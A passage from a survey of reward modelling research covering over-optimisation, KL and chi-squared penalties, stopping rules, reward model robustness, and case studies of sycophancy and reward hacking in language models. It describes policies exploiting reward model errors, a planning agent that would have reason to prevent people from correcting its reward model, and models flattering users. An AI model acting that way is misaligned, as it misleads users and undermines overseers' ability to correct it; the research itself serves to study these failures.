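Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general limit of this kind. They consider regret, here the difference in true reward between a good comparison policy $\pi^*$ and the method that developers use. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on answers from the starting policy. Coverage describes how readily the starting policy produces the good policy's answers:

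$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

If the good policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gives once in 100 attempts, then $C = 100$. A high $C$ therefore means poor coverage. For values of $C$ from 16 upwards, every method of choosing answers has some case in which its regret is at least

$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$, the bound is 0.25. If the good answer is a hundred times rarer, the squared error must be a hundred times smaller to keep the bound at 0.25. This makes reward modelling harder to use as a remedy, because a policy that has learned the wrong goal may rarely behave well.

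The result concerns worst cases, and many real tasks will be easier. But it explains why a reward model with low error on held-out answers from the starting policy can still be inaccurate on the optimised policy's answers, because optimisation raises the probability of answers that the starting policy rarely gave.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n over-optimises once $n$ is large enough. They propose an alternative that limits how much more likely any answer can become, so that generating more candidates doesn't eventually make results worse. On school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as $n$ increased, while the new method's did not fall.

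### When a KL penalty helps

The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity. In the example with flawed answers, a policy that always gives the flawed answer has a divergence of $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$. One that always gives a good answer with a starting probability of 1 in 100 has a divergence of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. The penalty for the flawed answer is therefore only twice as large, even though that answer is a hundred times rarer.

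Huang and colleagues' method uses the $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence, which grows with the ratio of the probabilities instead of its logarithm. It equals the coverage formula with $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$, minus 1. This gives 9,999 for the policy with the flawed answer and 99 for the policy with the good one, so it discourages rare answers much more strongly than a logarithmic penalty does. However, it discourages them whether they are good or bad.

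*Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the same idea to agents that act over many steps. The method penalises changes in which states the agent visits, because a small change in actions can lead to very different states. The paper proves that optimising a proxy reward with a $\chi^2$ penalty on these changes can improve the true reward. In its experiments, penalising changes in the states visited worked better than the usual penalty on actions, and $\chi^2$ often led to higher true reward than KL.

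How well a KL penalty works also depends on how extreme the reward model's errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish light-tailed errors, where extreme values are vanishingly rare, from heavy-tailed ones, where they are less rare. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain worthless answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it 1,000 points too high. A new policy that gives this answer 1% of the time raises its average score by about 10. Its divergence is only

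$$0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99\log 0.99 \approx 0.08,$$

and it is no better than the starting policy. With heavy-tailed errors, there are always rarer answers with even larger errors, so some policies can reach any average score at a divergence as close to zero as one likes. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Capping the reward model's scores rules them out.

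The KL penalty works much better if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to policies of ever higher true quality. They examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for word sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

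Independence is the less plausible assumption, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. In the example with flawed answers, errors never exceed 10 points, so they are not heavy-tailed, but strong optimisation still leads to the worst result because the only large error falls on a worthless answer. Errors caused by features such as length or confidence are also unlikely to be independent of quality.

### When to stop training

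Developers could avoid over-optimisation by stopping training early if they knew when true reward peaked. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why there is often a peak. An agent's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and the environment limits which combinations of frequencies are possible. Training on a proxy reward may improve the true reward until the agent reaches one of these limits, after which it may have to give up something valuable to raise the proxy further.

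Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between useful work and showy work, and starts by doing neither. An hour of useful work is truly worth 3 and an hour of showy work is worth 1, but their proxy rewards are 2 and 3. Training increases the hours spent on each in proportion to its proxy reward until all 10 are used.

| Stage | Useful hours | Showy hours | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
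| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time runs out | 4 | 6 | 26 | 18 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

Both rewards rise while there are unused hours. After that, each hour moved from useful to showy work adds 1 to the proxy and takes 2 from the true reward, so the best stopping point on this path is when all the hours are first in use. But if useful work were truly worth 1 and showy work 3, continuing past that point would raise the true reward from 22 to 30. A stopping rule therefore needs some information about how far the proxy might be from the true reward, and a cautious rule misses gains when the proxy is accurate.

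Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall in true reward. They also ran about 30,000 experiments in small simulated environments and found such a fall in 19.3% of them. The proxies were random mixtures of reward functions, so this figure doesn't estimate the risk for reward models that learn from people. It does show that a bad proxy doesn't always produce a visible peak and fall in true reward.

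Developers of language models can have people rate samples at intervals and stop training when the ratings fall. This requires new human feedback, because the reward model's score may still be rising. It also assumes that the decline is gradual enough for people to notice and does little harm before they do.

### Agents that plan

The Atari agents found the reward model's errors by trial and error, which gave people a chance to notice and correct them. A planning agent that knows or can estimate the reward model's scores might not need to try a behaviour first, because it can search its predictions for outcomes with extreme scores. Its first attempt to exploit an error could therefore cause harm before anyone has a chance to correct the reward model.

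In an extreme version, an agent gains access to the reward model's weights and computes which inputs would score highest. Optimising an input for an image classifier in this way can produce an image that the classifier confidently labels as a dog but that doesn't look like one to a person. The agent then looks for actions that would bring about the highest-scoring situation. It might also predict that people would correct the reward model after seeing the result. That correction would lower its future score under the current reward model, so the agent would have a reason to prevent it.

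This argument holds even if every human judgement is correct and the agent pursues the learned reward. However, it assumes that the agent has an accurate model of the world and that the reward model still has serious errors. Better reward models may be robust enough to avoid the problem, though they would have to be accurate across all the outcomes the agent could bring about. Designers could also penalise unfamiliar outcomes, but this would rule out beneficial changes along with harmful ones.

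Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise the concern in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They give conditions under which a highly capable agent that knows its environment tends to produce catastrophic outcomes when it maximises a fixed reward based on outcomes, such as one learned from human comparisons. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe. For instance, a coding agent that proposed random changes to an energy grid's software would rarely have one accepted, but an agent that was very good at maximising a score that rewards few outages and successful tests could do much more damage.

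The paper's explanation is that the reward contains too little information about what people want. A choice between two options supplies at most one bit, and under the paper's conditions, a safe reward would need impractically many. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results, much as best-of-n does best at a moderate $n$. The conclusion depends on the reward staying fixed and on real environments meeting the conditions, which is hard to check.

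### How over-optimisation differs from goal misgeneralisation

Both failures can produce a competent system that does the wrong thing, but they respond differently to training.

| | Over-optimisation | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model's score for the bad behaviour** | High | Low, if the reward model is correct |
| **When it appears** | As training leads the policy to new outputs | In new situations, after training that seemed to succeed |
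| **Effect of more training in the same situations** | Usually makes it worse | Doesn't reveal which goal was intended |
| **Effect of stopping earlier** | Can prevent it | Doesn't supply the missing information |

The CoinRun agent had an exact reward and did as well as possible on the training levels, so it was not over-optimised. The second group of Atari agents pursued the reward they were given, but that reward was wrong in the situations they reached, so they had not misgeneralised in this sense.

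Reward over-optimisation and goal misgeneralisation can also occur together. A policy that trains on an over-optimised reward may learn a general habit, such as giving long and confident answers, and carry it into new situations. Correcting the reward model afterwards doesn't remove the habit until the policy trains again.

Repairing a misgeneralised policy also brings back the risk of over-optimisation. Suppose a policy has learned the wrong goal so firmly that it does the right thing only once in 10,000 attempts. Making it do so every time requires a KL divergence of about 9.2, the same as making the earlier policy always give its flawed answer. A strong KL penalty would therefore preserve the wrong goal, while one weak enough to let the policy change its goal would also let it move far enough to exploit the reward model's errors. The repair can work only if the reward model is accurate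 on the behaviour that the policy has yet to learn.

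## Do reward models hold up on new tasks, prompts and raters?

A policy can make its reward model inaccurate by learning to produce unusual outputs. Even when the policy hasn't changed, users can still ask about new subjects, phrase familiar questions differently, or want things that the original raters didn't. Reward models usually become less accurate in these cases, sometimes by a few percentage points and sometimes until they are little better than guessing. This limits their use against goal misgeneralisation, because a reward model can correct a policy in a new situation only if its scores still reflect the intended goal there.

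Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from its training data. Because these come from the same prompts and raters, a reward model can score well on them even if it has learned the wrong features, as Tien and colleagues found with simulated robots. Comparisons that differ from the training data are a better test.

### Rewording the same comparisons

The easiest test is to reword existing comparisons in ways that don't affect which answer is better. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) did this in *reWordBench*, applying 28 kinds of change to the answer pairs in RewardBench. Some imitate everyday noise, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others are more artificial, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the answers.

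Ten of the top reward models on RewardBench, large and small, became substantially less accurate, and under some of the harsher changes they did worse than guessing. One reason is that part of their original score on the mathematics questions came from recognising the format of the solutions. In RewardBench, every correct solution gave its final result in a box, and every wrong one gave it under the heading "Answer". When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. Held-out questions with the same formats would not have revealed this problem.

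The changes also altered the ranking of the reward models. Among the seven that output a score directly, the most accurate one lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer $y$ and a paraphrase $\tilde y$. Their training data gave each answer a target score $s$, and for each prompt $x$ they minimised

$$\left(\hat r(x,y)-s\right)^2 + \alpha\left(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,\tilde y)\right)^2,$$

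with $\alpha = 10$. If the model scores an answer 4 and its paraphrase 3, the second term adds 10 to the loss. The table gives percentage accuracy with and without this penalty.

| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary training, original text | Ordinary training, altered text | Paraphrase penalty, original text | Paraphrase penalty, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
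| Hard chat | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty reduced accuracy on the original text in all four parts but raised it on the altered text in three. A developer who looked only at the standard benchmark would have rejected the more robust model. That model also held up better under changes it had not trained on. When the researchers used each reward model to select answers or train policies, a language model judge preferred the robust model's results in up to 59% of cases.

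All these inputs were in English. One change was to translate the text into Spanish and back into English before the reward model scored it. Other languages need separate tests, such as the multilingual benchmark M-RewardBench.

### Moving to another dataset

A new dataset can change the topics, the style of the answers and the raters at once. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested reward models on new datasets using three collections of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained on only one collection and tested on the other two in the same category.

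The study concerns weak-to-strong learning, in which a more capable model learns from a less capable one. Researchers use it to simulate a future in which people must supervise systems that outperform them. Le and colleagues trained a small reward model, the teacher, on half of a dataset with its original labels, used it to label the other half, and then trained a larger model, the student, on those new labels. They used Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, then repeated the experiment with Qwen models of 1.7 billion and 8 billion.

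The table shows the Llama models' percentage accuracy, averaged over three random seeds. All of them trained on HelpSteer3, a collection of graded human judgements, except in the last row. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings, and Anthropic Helpful's come from people choosing between two answers.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0 | 63.9 | 53.0 |
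| Large student, teacher's labels | 75.7 | 68.7 | 54.4 |
| Large student, teacher's labels, with ANCHOR | 77.6 | 71.8 | 61.2 |
| Large model, HelpSteer3's own labels | 79.3 | 73.5 | 61.0 |
| Large model, labels of the dataset in that column | 79.3 | 77.3 | 72.6 |

The ordinary student outperforms its teacher on HelpSteer3 and comes within four points of a model trained on the original labels. But its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful is only 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

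Le and colleagues summarised all the tests by comparing each student with a large model trained on the test dataset's own labels. Ordinary students fell short by an average of 1.01 points on the dataset they had trained on and 6.37 points on the others. They still beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on new datasets, but both students and teachers were often far less accurate there.

The teacher's mistakes explain little of the shortfall. A large model trained on the original labels of one dataset fell 5.22 points short on the others, and learning from a weak teacher added only 1.15 points to that gap. The result therefore matters for reward modelling in general.

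The average also hides a difference between the two categories. The paper's accuracies imply that ordinary students fell about 9.7 points short on new helpfulness datasets but only 3.0 on new harmlessness datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, students trained on other datasets did better than the large model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels. With Llama, for example, the student trained on RAIL reached 95.7%, against 89.3% for the large model. Moving to a new dataset therefore does not always lower accuracy, and some training data may teach a criterion better than data from the same source as the test.

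### Raters with different values

A reward model can also fail on a new group of raters because that group wants something else. Suppose two groups agree on 80% of comparisons, and a reward model predicts the first group's choices with 95% accuracy whether or not the groups agree. It will predict the second group's choices correctly in

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 77\%$$

of cases. Held-out comparisons from the first group would still show 95%. Better training can't remove this loss, because any single ranking must disappoint one group whenever they disagree. Averaged over the two groups, no such reward model can exceed 90%.

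It is unclear how much of the loss between datasets comes from differences like this. On average, HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long as Anthropic Helpful's, and its preferred answers are about seven times as long. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effect of such differences from the effect of what the raters wanted. Researchers could separate the two by asking several groups to judge the same answers.

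### What ANCHOR recovers

Le and colleagues suggest that a pretrained language model already represents much that is useful for judging answers. Training on one collection may then shift those representations towards features peculiar to that collection. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises such shifts. It keeps a frozen copy of the student from before training and adds a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\overline{(h-h_0)^2}.$$

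Here $h$ and $h_0$ are the final-layer activity of the student and the frozen copy on the same answer. The bar denotes an average over the answer's word fragments and the layer's components. The penalty applies to both answers in a pair, and its strength $\lambda$ was 0.0001.

ANCHOR reduced the average shortfall on new datasets from 6.37 to 5.45 points, and students slightly outperformed the model with original labels on their own dataset. The part of the shortfall due to the weak teacher fell from 1.15 points to 0.23, but the other 5.22 points remained. In one case ANCHOR lowered the score. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful with ANCHOR and 59.4% without it, the same as its teacher.

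Some evidence supports the proposed explanation. ANCHOR generally kept the student's representations closer to the originals. A simple classifier that used the student's frozen representations also predicted preferences better, with 60.0% accuracy on Anthropic Helpful against 55.1% without ANCHOR. But the strongest penalty, which kept the representations closest to the originals, gave less accurate reward models than a weaker one. Some change in the representations is evidently useful, and the size of the change alone doesn't show whether a reward model will transfer.

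The researchers also used the Llama reward models to choose the best of four UltraFeedback answers. An ordinary student trained on UltraFeedback chose correctly 53.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for one trained on HelpSteer3. ANCHOR raised the HelpSteer3 student's accuracy to 48.9%. A reward model that loses accuracy on a new dataset can therefore choose worse answers, though the study didn't train policies on these rewards.

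### When the labeller is on unfamiliar ground

Le and colleagues' teachers labelled data from the same dataset they had trained on. In practice, people may have to judge unfamiliar subjects. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* by having weak models label unfamiliar data. In one image-recognition test, the strong model did worse than its weak teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

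Their preference experiments had better results. Weak models trained on helpfulness comparisons labelled harmlessness comparisons, and a larger language model was then trained directly on those labels. The larger model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 61.4%, compared with 59.8% for the weak model and 67.0% for a strong model trained on the correct labels. When the weak models were trained on harmlessness comparisons instead, the larger model's win rate was almost the same, at 61.5%. But the experiment with unfamiliar data had three times as many training examples, so the similar win rates don't show that unfamiliarity did no damage.

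The RAVEN method combines several weak labellers. A strong model first trains on examples on which all the labellers agree, then learns how much weight to give each labeller. With three labellers, RAVEN raised the win rate on unfamiliar data to 64.0%. In the image tasks, it usually gave the most weight to the labeller that was most accurate on the new data, although it had no correct labels to check against.

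A similar approach might help a reward model learn from raters of uneven reliability. However, the labellers in the main experiments differed only in their random seeds, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the diversity of human raters. Reliable raters can also disagree over values, and giving more weight to one group wouldn't make its preferences right.

### A robot's reward for unfamiliar objects

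A person who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush may want it to pack paintbrushes, painting supplies or art supplies in general. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to choose between such interpretations. The robot arm first learns a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as the distance between the gripper and each object.

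GPT-4o then reads descriptions of the demonstrated movements and of default movements in the same scenes, and infers what the person wanted, such as "pack art supplies". When new objects appear, it matches each one to a training object that plays the same role under that intent, or marks it as irrelevant. Modelling clay would count as a paintbrush, while a toothbrush would be irrelevant despite its similar name and shape. The original reward then scores the robot's possible movements as if they involved the matched objects, so the reward needs no retraining.

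The researchers tested GIFT with more than 50 unfamiliar objects in four simulated tasks: carrying a mug, sweeping around a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. They measured how often the reward ranked the preferred movement higher in 250 pairs per scene. They compared GIFT with methods that matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by asking GPT-4o without telling it the inferred intent. GIFT beat the next best method by about 20% in packing and storing and by 7% in the other two tasks. In two tasks on a real robot arm, GIFT correctly favoured packing modelling clay and storing an iPhone over the irrelevant objects.

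GIFT adds information that the demonstrations lack. The demonstrations fit several intents, and GPT-4o uses its general knowledge to choose one. The researchers also steered that choice by instructing GPT-4o to name categories rather than particular objects. This suited their tasks but would mislead the robot if someone wanted only paintbrushes packed. Amin and colleagues note that the language model may infer an intent that is too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT cannot abstain when its inference is uncertain. Their experiments also gave GIFT text labels for the objects, which might be wrong or missing in a real home.

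The paper includes a guarantee that matching can't distort the reward very much. If $K_t$ is the similarity between the actual and matched situations at step $t$, from 0 to 1, the difference in total reward is at most

$$L\sum_t (1-K_t),$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the reward can change as similarity falls. But this compares GIFT's score with the score the learned reward would have given the unfamiliar situation directly. That direct score is the one GIFT is meant to replace because it may be wrong, so the bound doesn't show that GIFT's score is close to what the person wants.

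### What benchmark scores predict

Benchmarks let developers compare reward models without training a policy on each one. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the collection of answer pairs that Wu and colleagues later altered. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policies after training.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from real users. In most sections, the reward model must pick one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Another section has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring "red" to "green". Reward models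 scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original benchmark.

Scores on the new benchmark predict best-of-n results well. The researchers used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to questions on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. However, all the answers came from the same language model, and choosing the best of 16 shifts the output only slightly from the starting policy, by a KL divergence of about 1.8. The test therefore included few of the unusual answers that strong optimisation produces.

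The scores were a much poorer guide for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very low benchmark scores were some warning of poor results. But reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored around 60, as long as they suited the policy. Results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all, and the researchers found the same weakness in other benchmarks.

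Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. According to Malik and colleagues, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the spread of scores across a policy's answers to the same prompt affects training as well. For example, two reward models might rank three answers correctly, one with scores of 0, 1 and 2 and the other with 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. They are equally accurate, but reinforcement learning changes an answer's probability according to how far its score is from the average, so the policy learns very little from the second.

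Even a perfect correlation with these results would be little evidence about goal misgeneralisation, because the policies' tests mostly measure skills such as solving mathematics problems. A benchmark for goal misgeneralisation would need situations in which pursuing the intended goal and pursuing a likely proxy lead to different behaviour, and it would have to test how policies act in those situations after training on the reward model.

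A new benchmark can also become a test on familiar data when later researchers use part of it to develop their methods. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for instance, develops instructions for AI judges using 100 cases from each of five sections of RewardBench 2, then tests those instructions on the remaining cases. However, it also reports results on the original RewardBench.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own base model and prompts, rather than use the reward model itself. This makes a reward model less useful as a permanent record of the intended goal. If developers replace the policy with one built on a different base model, they may have to train a new reward model and check again that it has learned the intended goal.

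## Where has reward modelling fallen short in large language models?

In most of the failures that developers and researchers have traced in detail, the reward favoured the bad behaviour because the feedback or the reward model was flawed, and the policy learned roughly what it was rewarded for. Goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense means that a model pursues another goal even though its learned reward is correct, and clear cases of this in language models are harder to find. One reason is that telling the two kinds of failure apart requires the reward model's score for the bad behaviour, which published accounts often leave out.

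### InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting

The InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues contains an early possible example of this failure. Given the question of how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the original GPT-3 continued with a list of similar questions, such as how to get out of paying for a car. InstructGPT wrote a paragraph of practical advice, although OpenAI had fine-tuned it to be helpful, truthful and harmless.

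Shah and colleagues list this as a "possible example" of goal misgeneralisation. They speculate that the fine-tuning included few harmful questions. On harmless questions, a policy that always gives an informative answer earns the same reward as one that does so only when the answer is harmless. Training would then have given the model little reason to learn one goal rather than the other, as with the coin and the wall.

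However, OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when comparing answers for training. If they would have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, the feedback was at fault and the policy did what it was rewarded for. One of InstructGPT's developers told Shah and colleagues that the labels for such answers were probably noisy, because some labellers preferred the harmful answer and others did not. If the labellers split evenly, a Bradley-Terry model would give the advice and the refusal the same score, and what the policy had learned from innocent questions could determine which one it gave.

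Scoring both answers with InstructGPT's reward model would help identify which link failed. A higher score for the refusal would show that the policy had misgeneralised. If the advice scored higher, that would point to an earlier link, and labellers' judgements of the same pair would show whether the reward model had learned their preference correctly. Shah and colleagues report no such scores, so the evidence doesn't rule out any of the three links.

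### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the new version was too eager to please. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

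OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the reinforcement learning combined several reward signals with different weights, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data.

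Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the gap in total score by 0.4 points in favour of the flattering answer. The frank answer still leads by 0.6 points after any one change and by 0.2 after any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and further training makes it more common.

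Most of the evidence suggests that the problem arose because the feedback didn't capture what OpenAI intended. OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, but a thumbs-up records only that a user liked an answer. The reward model may also have contributed. Users don't rate the answers a policy writes during training, so OpenAI presumably needed a model to predict their ratings, and the company hasn't said how accurate the predictions were. Nothing in the two accounts suggests that the policy pursued a goal other than the one its combined reward favoured.

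OpenAI called this an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change the signal caused.

OpenAI's tests before launch had the same weakness as the reward. In a small user trial, the company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results were good. Its other behaviour evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve launches tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in the trial liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision, and said it would add tests for sycophancy and block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

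### From raters' preferences to a sycophantic policy

Researchers had linked sycophancy to human feedback well before this update. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five leading AI assistants. They also found that human preference data tended to favour answers matching the user's views over accurate ones.

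Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such a preference reaches the policy. Under the usual KL penalty of strength $\eta$, which keeps training close to the starting policy $\pi_0$, the best policy for a given prompt is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\eta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{\hat r(y')/\eta}}.$$

Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting policy agrees with it 20% of the time. The table shows how often the trained policy agrees if every agreeing answer scores 1 point above, or 1 point below, every answer that corrects the user.

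| Strength of KL penalty ($\eta$) | Agreement scores 1 point higher | Agreement scores 1 point lower |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 8% |
| 1/2 | 65% | 3% |
| 1/3 | 83% | 1% |

The same training procedure can thus increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on whether the reward model gives higher scores to answers that agree with the user or to answers that correct them. It has almost no effect on prompts where the starting policy already corrects the user nearly every time, because there are hardly any agreeing answers to reinforce.

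The reward model's preference comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a reward model that fits people's choices exactly, agreement gets the higher average score only if the average log-odds of raters preferring it are positive. Agreement can therefore score lower on average even when raters lean towards it in most pairs. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth because that correction is especially good. The log-odds are about 0.2 for each of the nine pairs and −4.6 for the tenth. Their average is −0.28, so the reward model would favour correction on average.

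The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a wrong suggestion from the user, or a challenge to a correct answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

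Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy reflects people's preferences and isn't a failure of reward modelling. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because it measured the reward models' scores and not the judgements of the raters whose comparisons trained them. Some of the models' preference for agreement could have arisen when they generalised from other comparisons. The theory doesn't settle the question either, since it assumes the reward model makes no such errors.

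They also conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. A user who holds a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that confirms it, whereas an independent rater may not share the belief. The GPT-4o update fits this conjecture because its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from people judging answers to their own prompts, but nobody seems to have tested the idea directly.

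As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. In the example, the penalty is 1 point and agreement returns to 20%. The penalty can't remove sycophancy that existed before training. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers did not test the penalty in training.

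### Sycophancy before the reward model

A reward model can't be the origin of behaviour that appears before it is used in training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for sycophancy at each available stage in five families of open models. The stages were the base model (which has only learned to predict text), supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training and the final release. The preference training was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

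Researchers asked models multiple-choice questions and measured how far each model's own answer led the alternative in log-odds. Then they added a claim to the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the lead shrank. A claim that reduces the lead by 2 points will overturn a lead of 1 but not a lead of 6. Such claims influenced every base model, and a professor's claim generally had more influence than an unreliable stranger's. Later training multiplied the leads by between two and twenty, so the released models changed their answers less often even though the claims had no less influence on the log-odds. A developer who counted only changed answers might think that training had removed this influence.

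The result was different in conversation, when the researchers responded to a correct answer by saying they didn't think it was right and asking whether the model was sure. Base models mostly kept their answers. Released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely, and 6% to 52% of those they had held most firmly. When the researchers suggested a specific wrong answer, models trained beyond the base stage adopted it in 61% to 100% of cases.

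In Tülu 3, an open model with public training stages, this tendency to give in was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO reduced it, but in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Preference training can therefore weaken or strengthen sycophancy, and the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning deserve as much scrutiny as the reward. The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two-turn conversations, so larger models that reason at length may behave differently.

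### Habits that raters cannot see in a single answer

Raters usually judge one pair of answers at a time, so a mannerism that is harmless in one answer can spread to thousands without any single comparison revealing a problem.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) observed this in a language model with 35 billion parameters. They trained one version to reply to patients as a clinical counsellor and another to write short stories. The counselling reward model learned from clinical psychologists' annotations, so untrained raters were not the problem. The story reward model learned from people's preferences between stories.

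Both policies became over-optimised within 200 training steps. The reward models' scores kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Almost all the stories ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

The researchers also trained policies with penalties that changed during training. Every five steps, a second language model read a sample of answers and described any undesirable patterns it found among the high-scoring ones. A third model checked every answer for the patterns on the current list, and each match carried a half-point penalty. The table compares the two approaches on benchmarks, which are proxies for true quality and use different scales.

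| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The policies with penalties did better on the benchmarks even though the reward models scored them lower, which is good evidence that the reward models overrated the patterns. But the feedback is also partly at fault. As Baldo and colleagues point out, opening a reply with "Okay" is harmless unless most replies do it. A psychologist comparing two replies therefore has no reason to mark one down for opening that way. Even a reward model that reproduced the psychologists' judgements perfectly could not tell how common the opening is, because it too scores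 one reply at a time.

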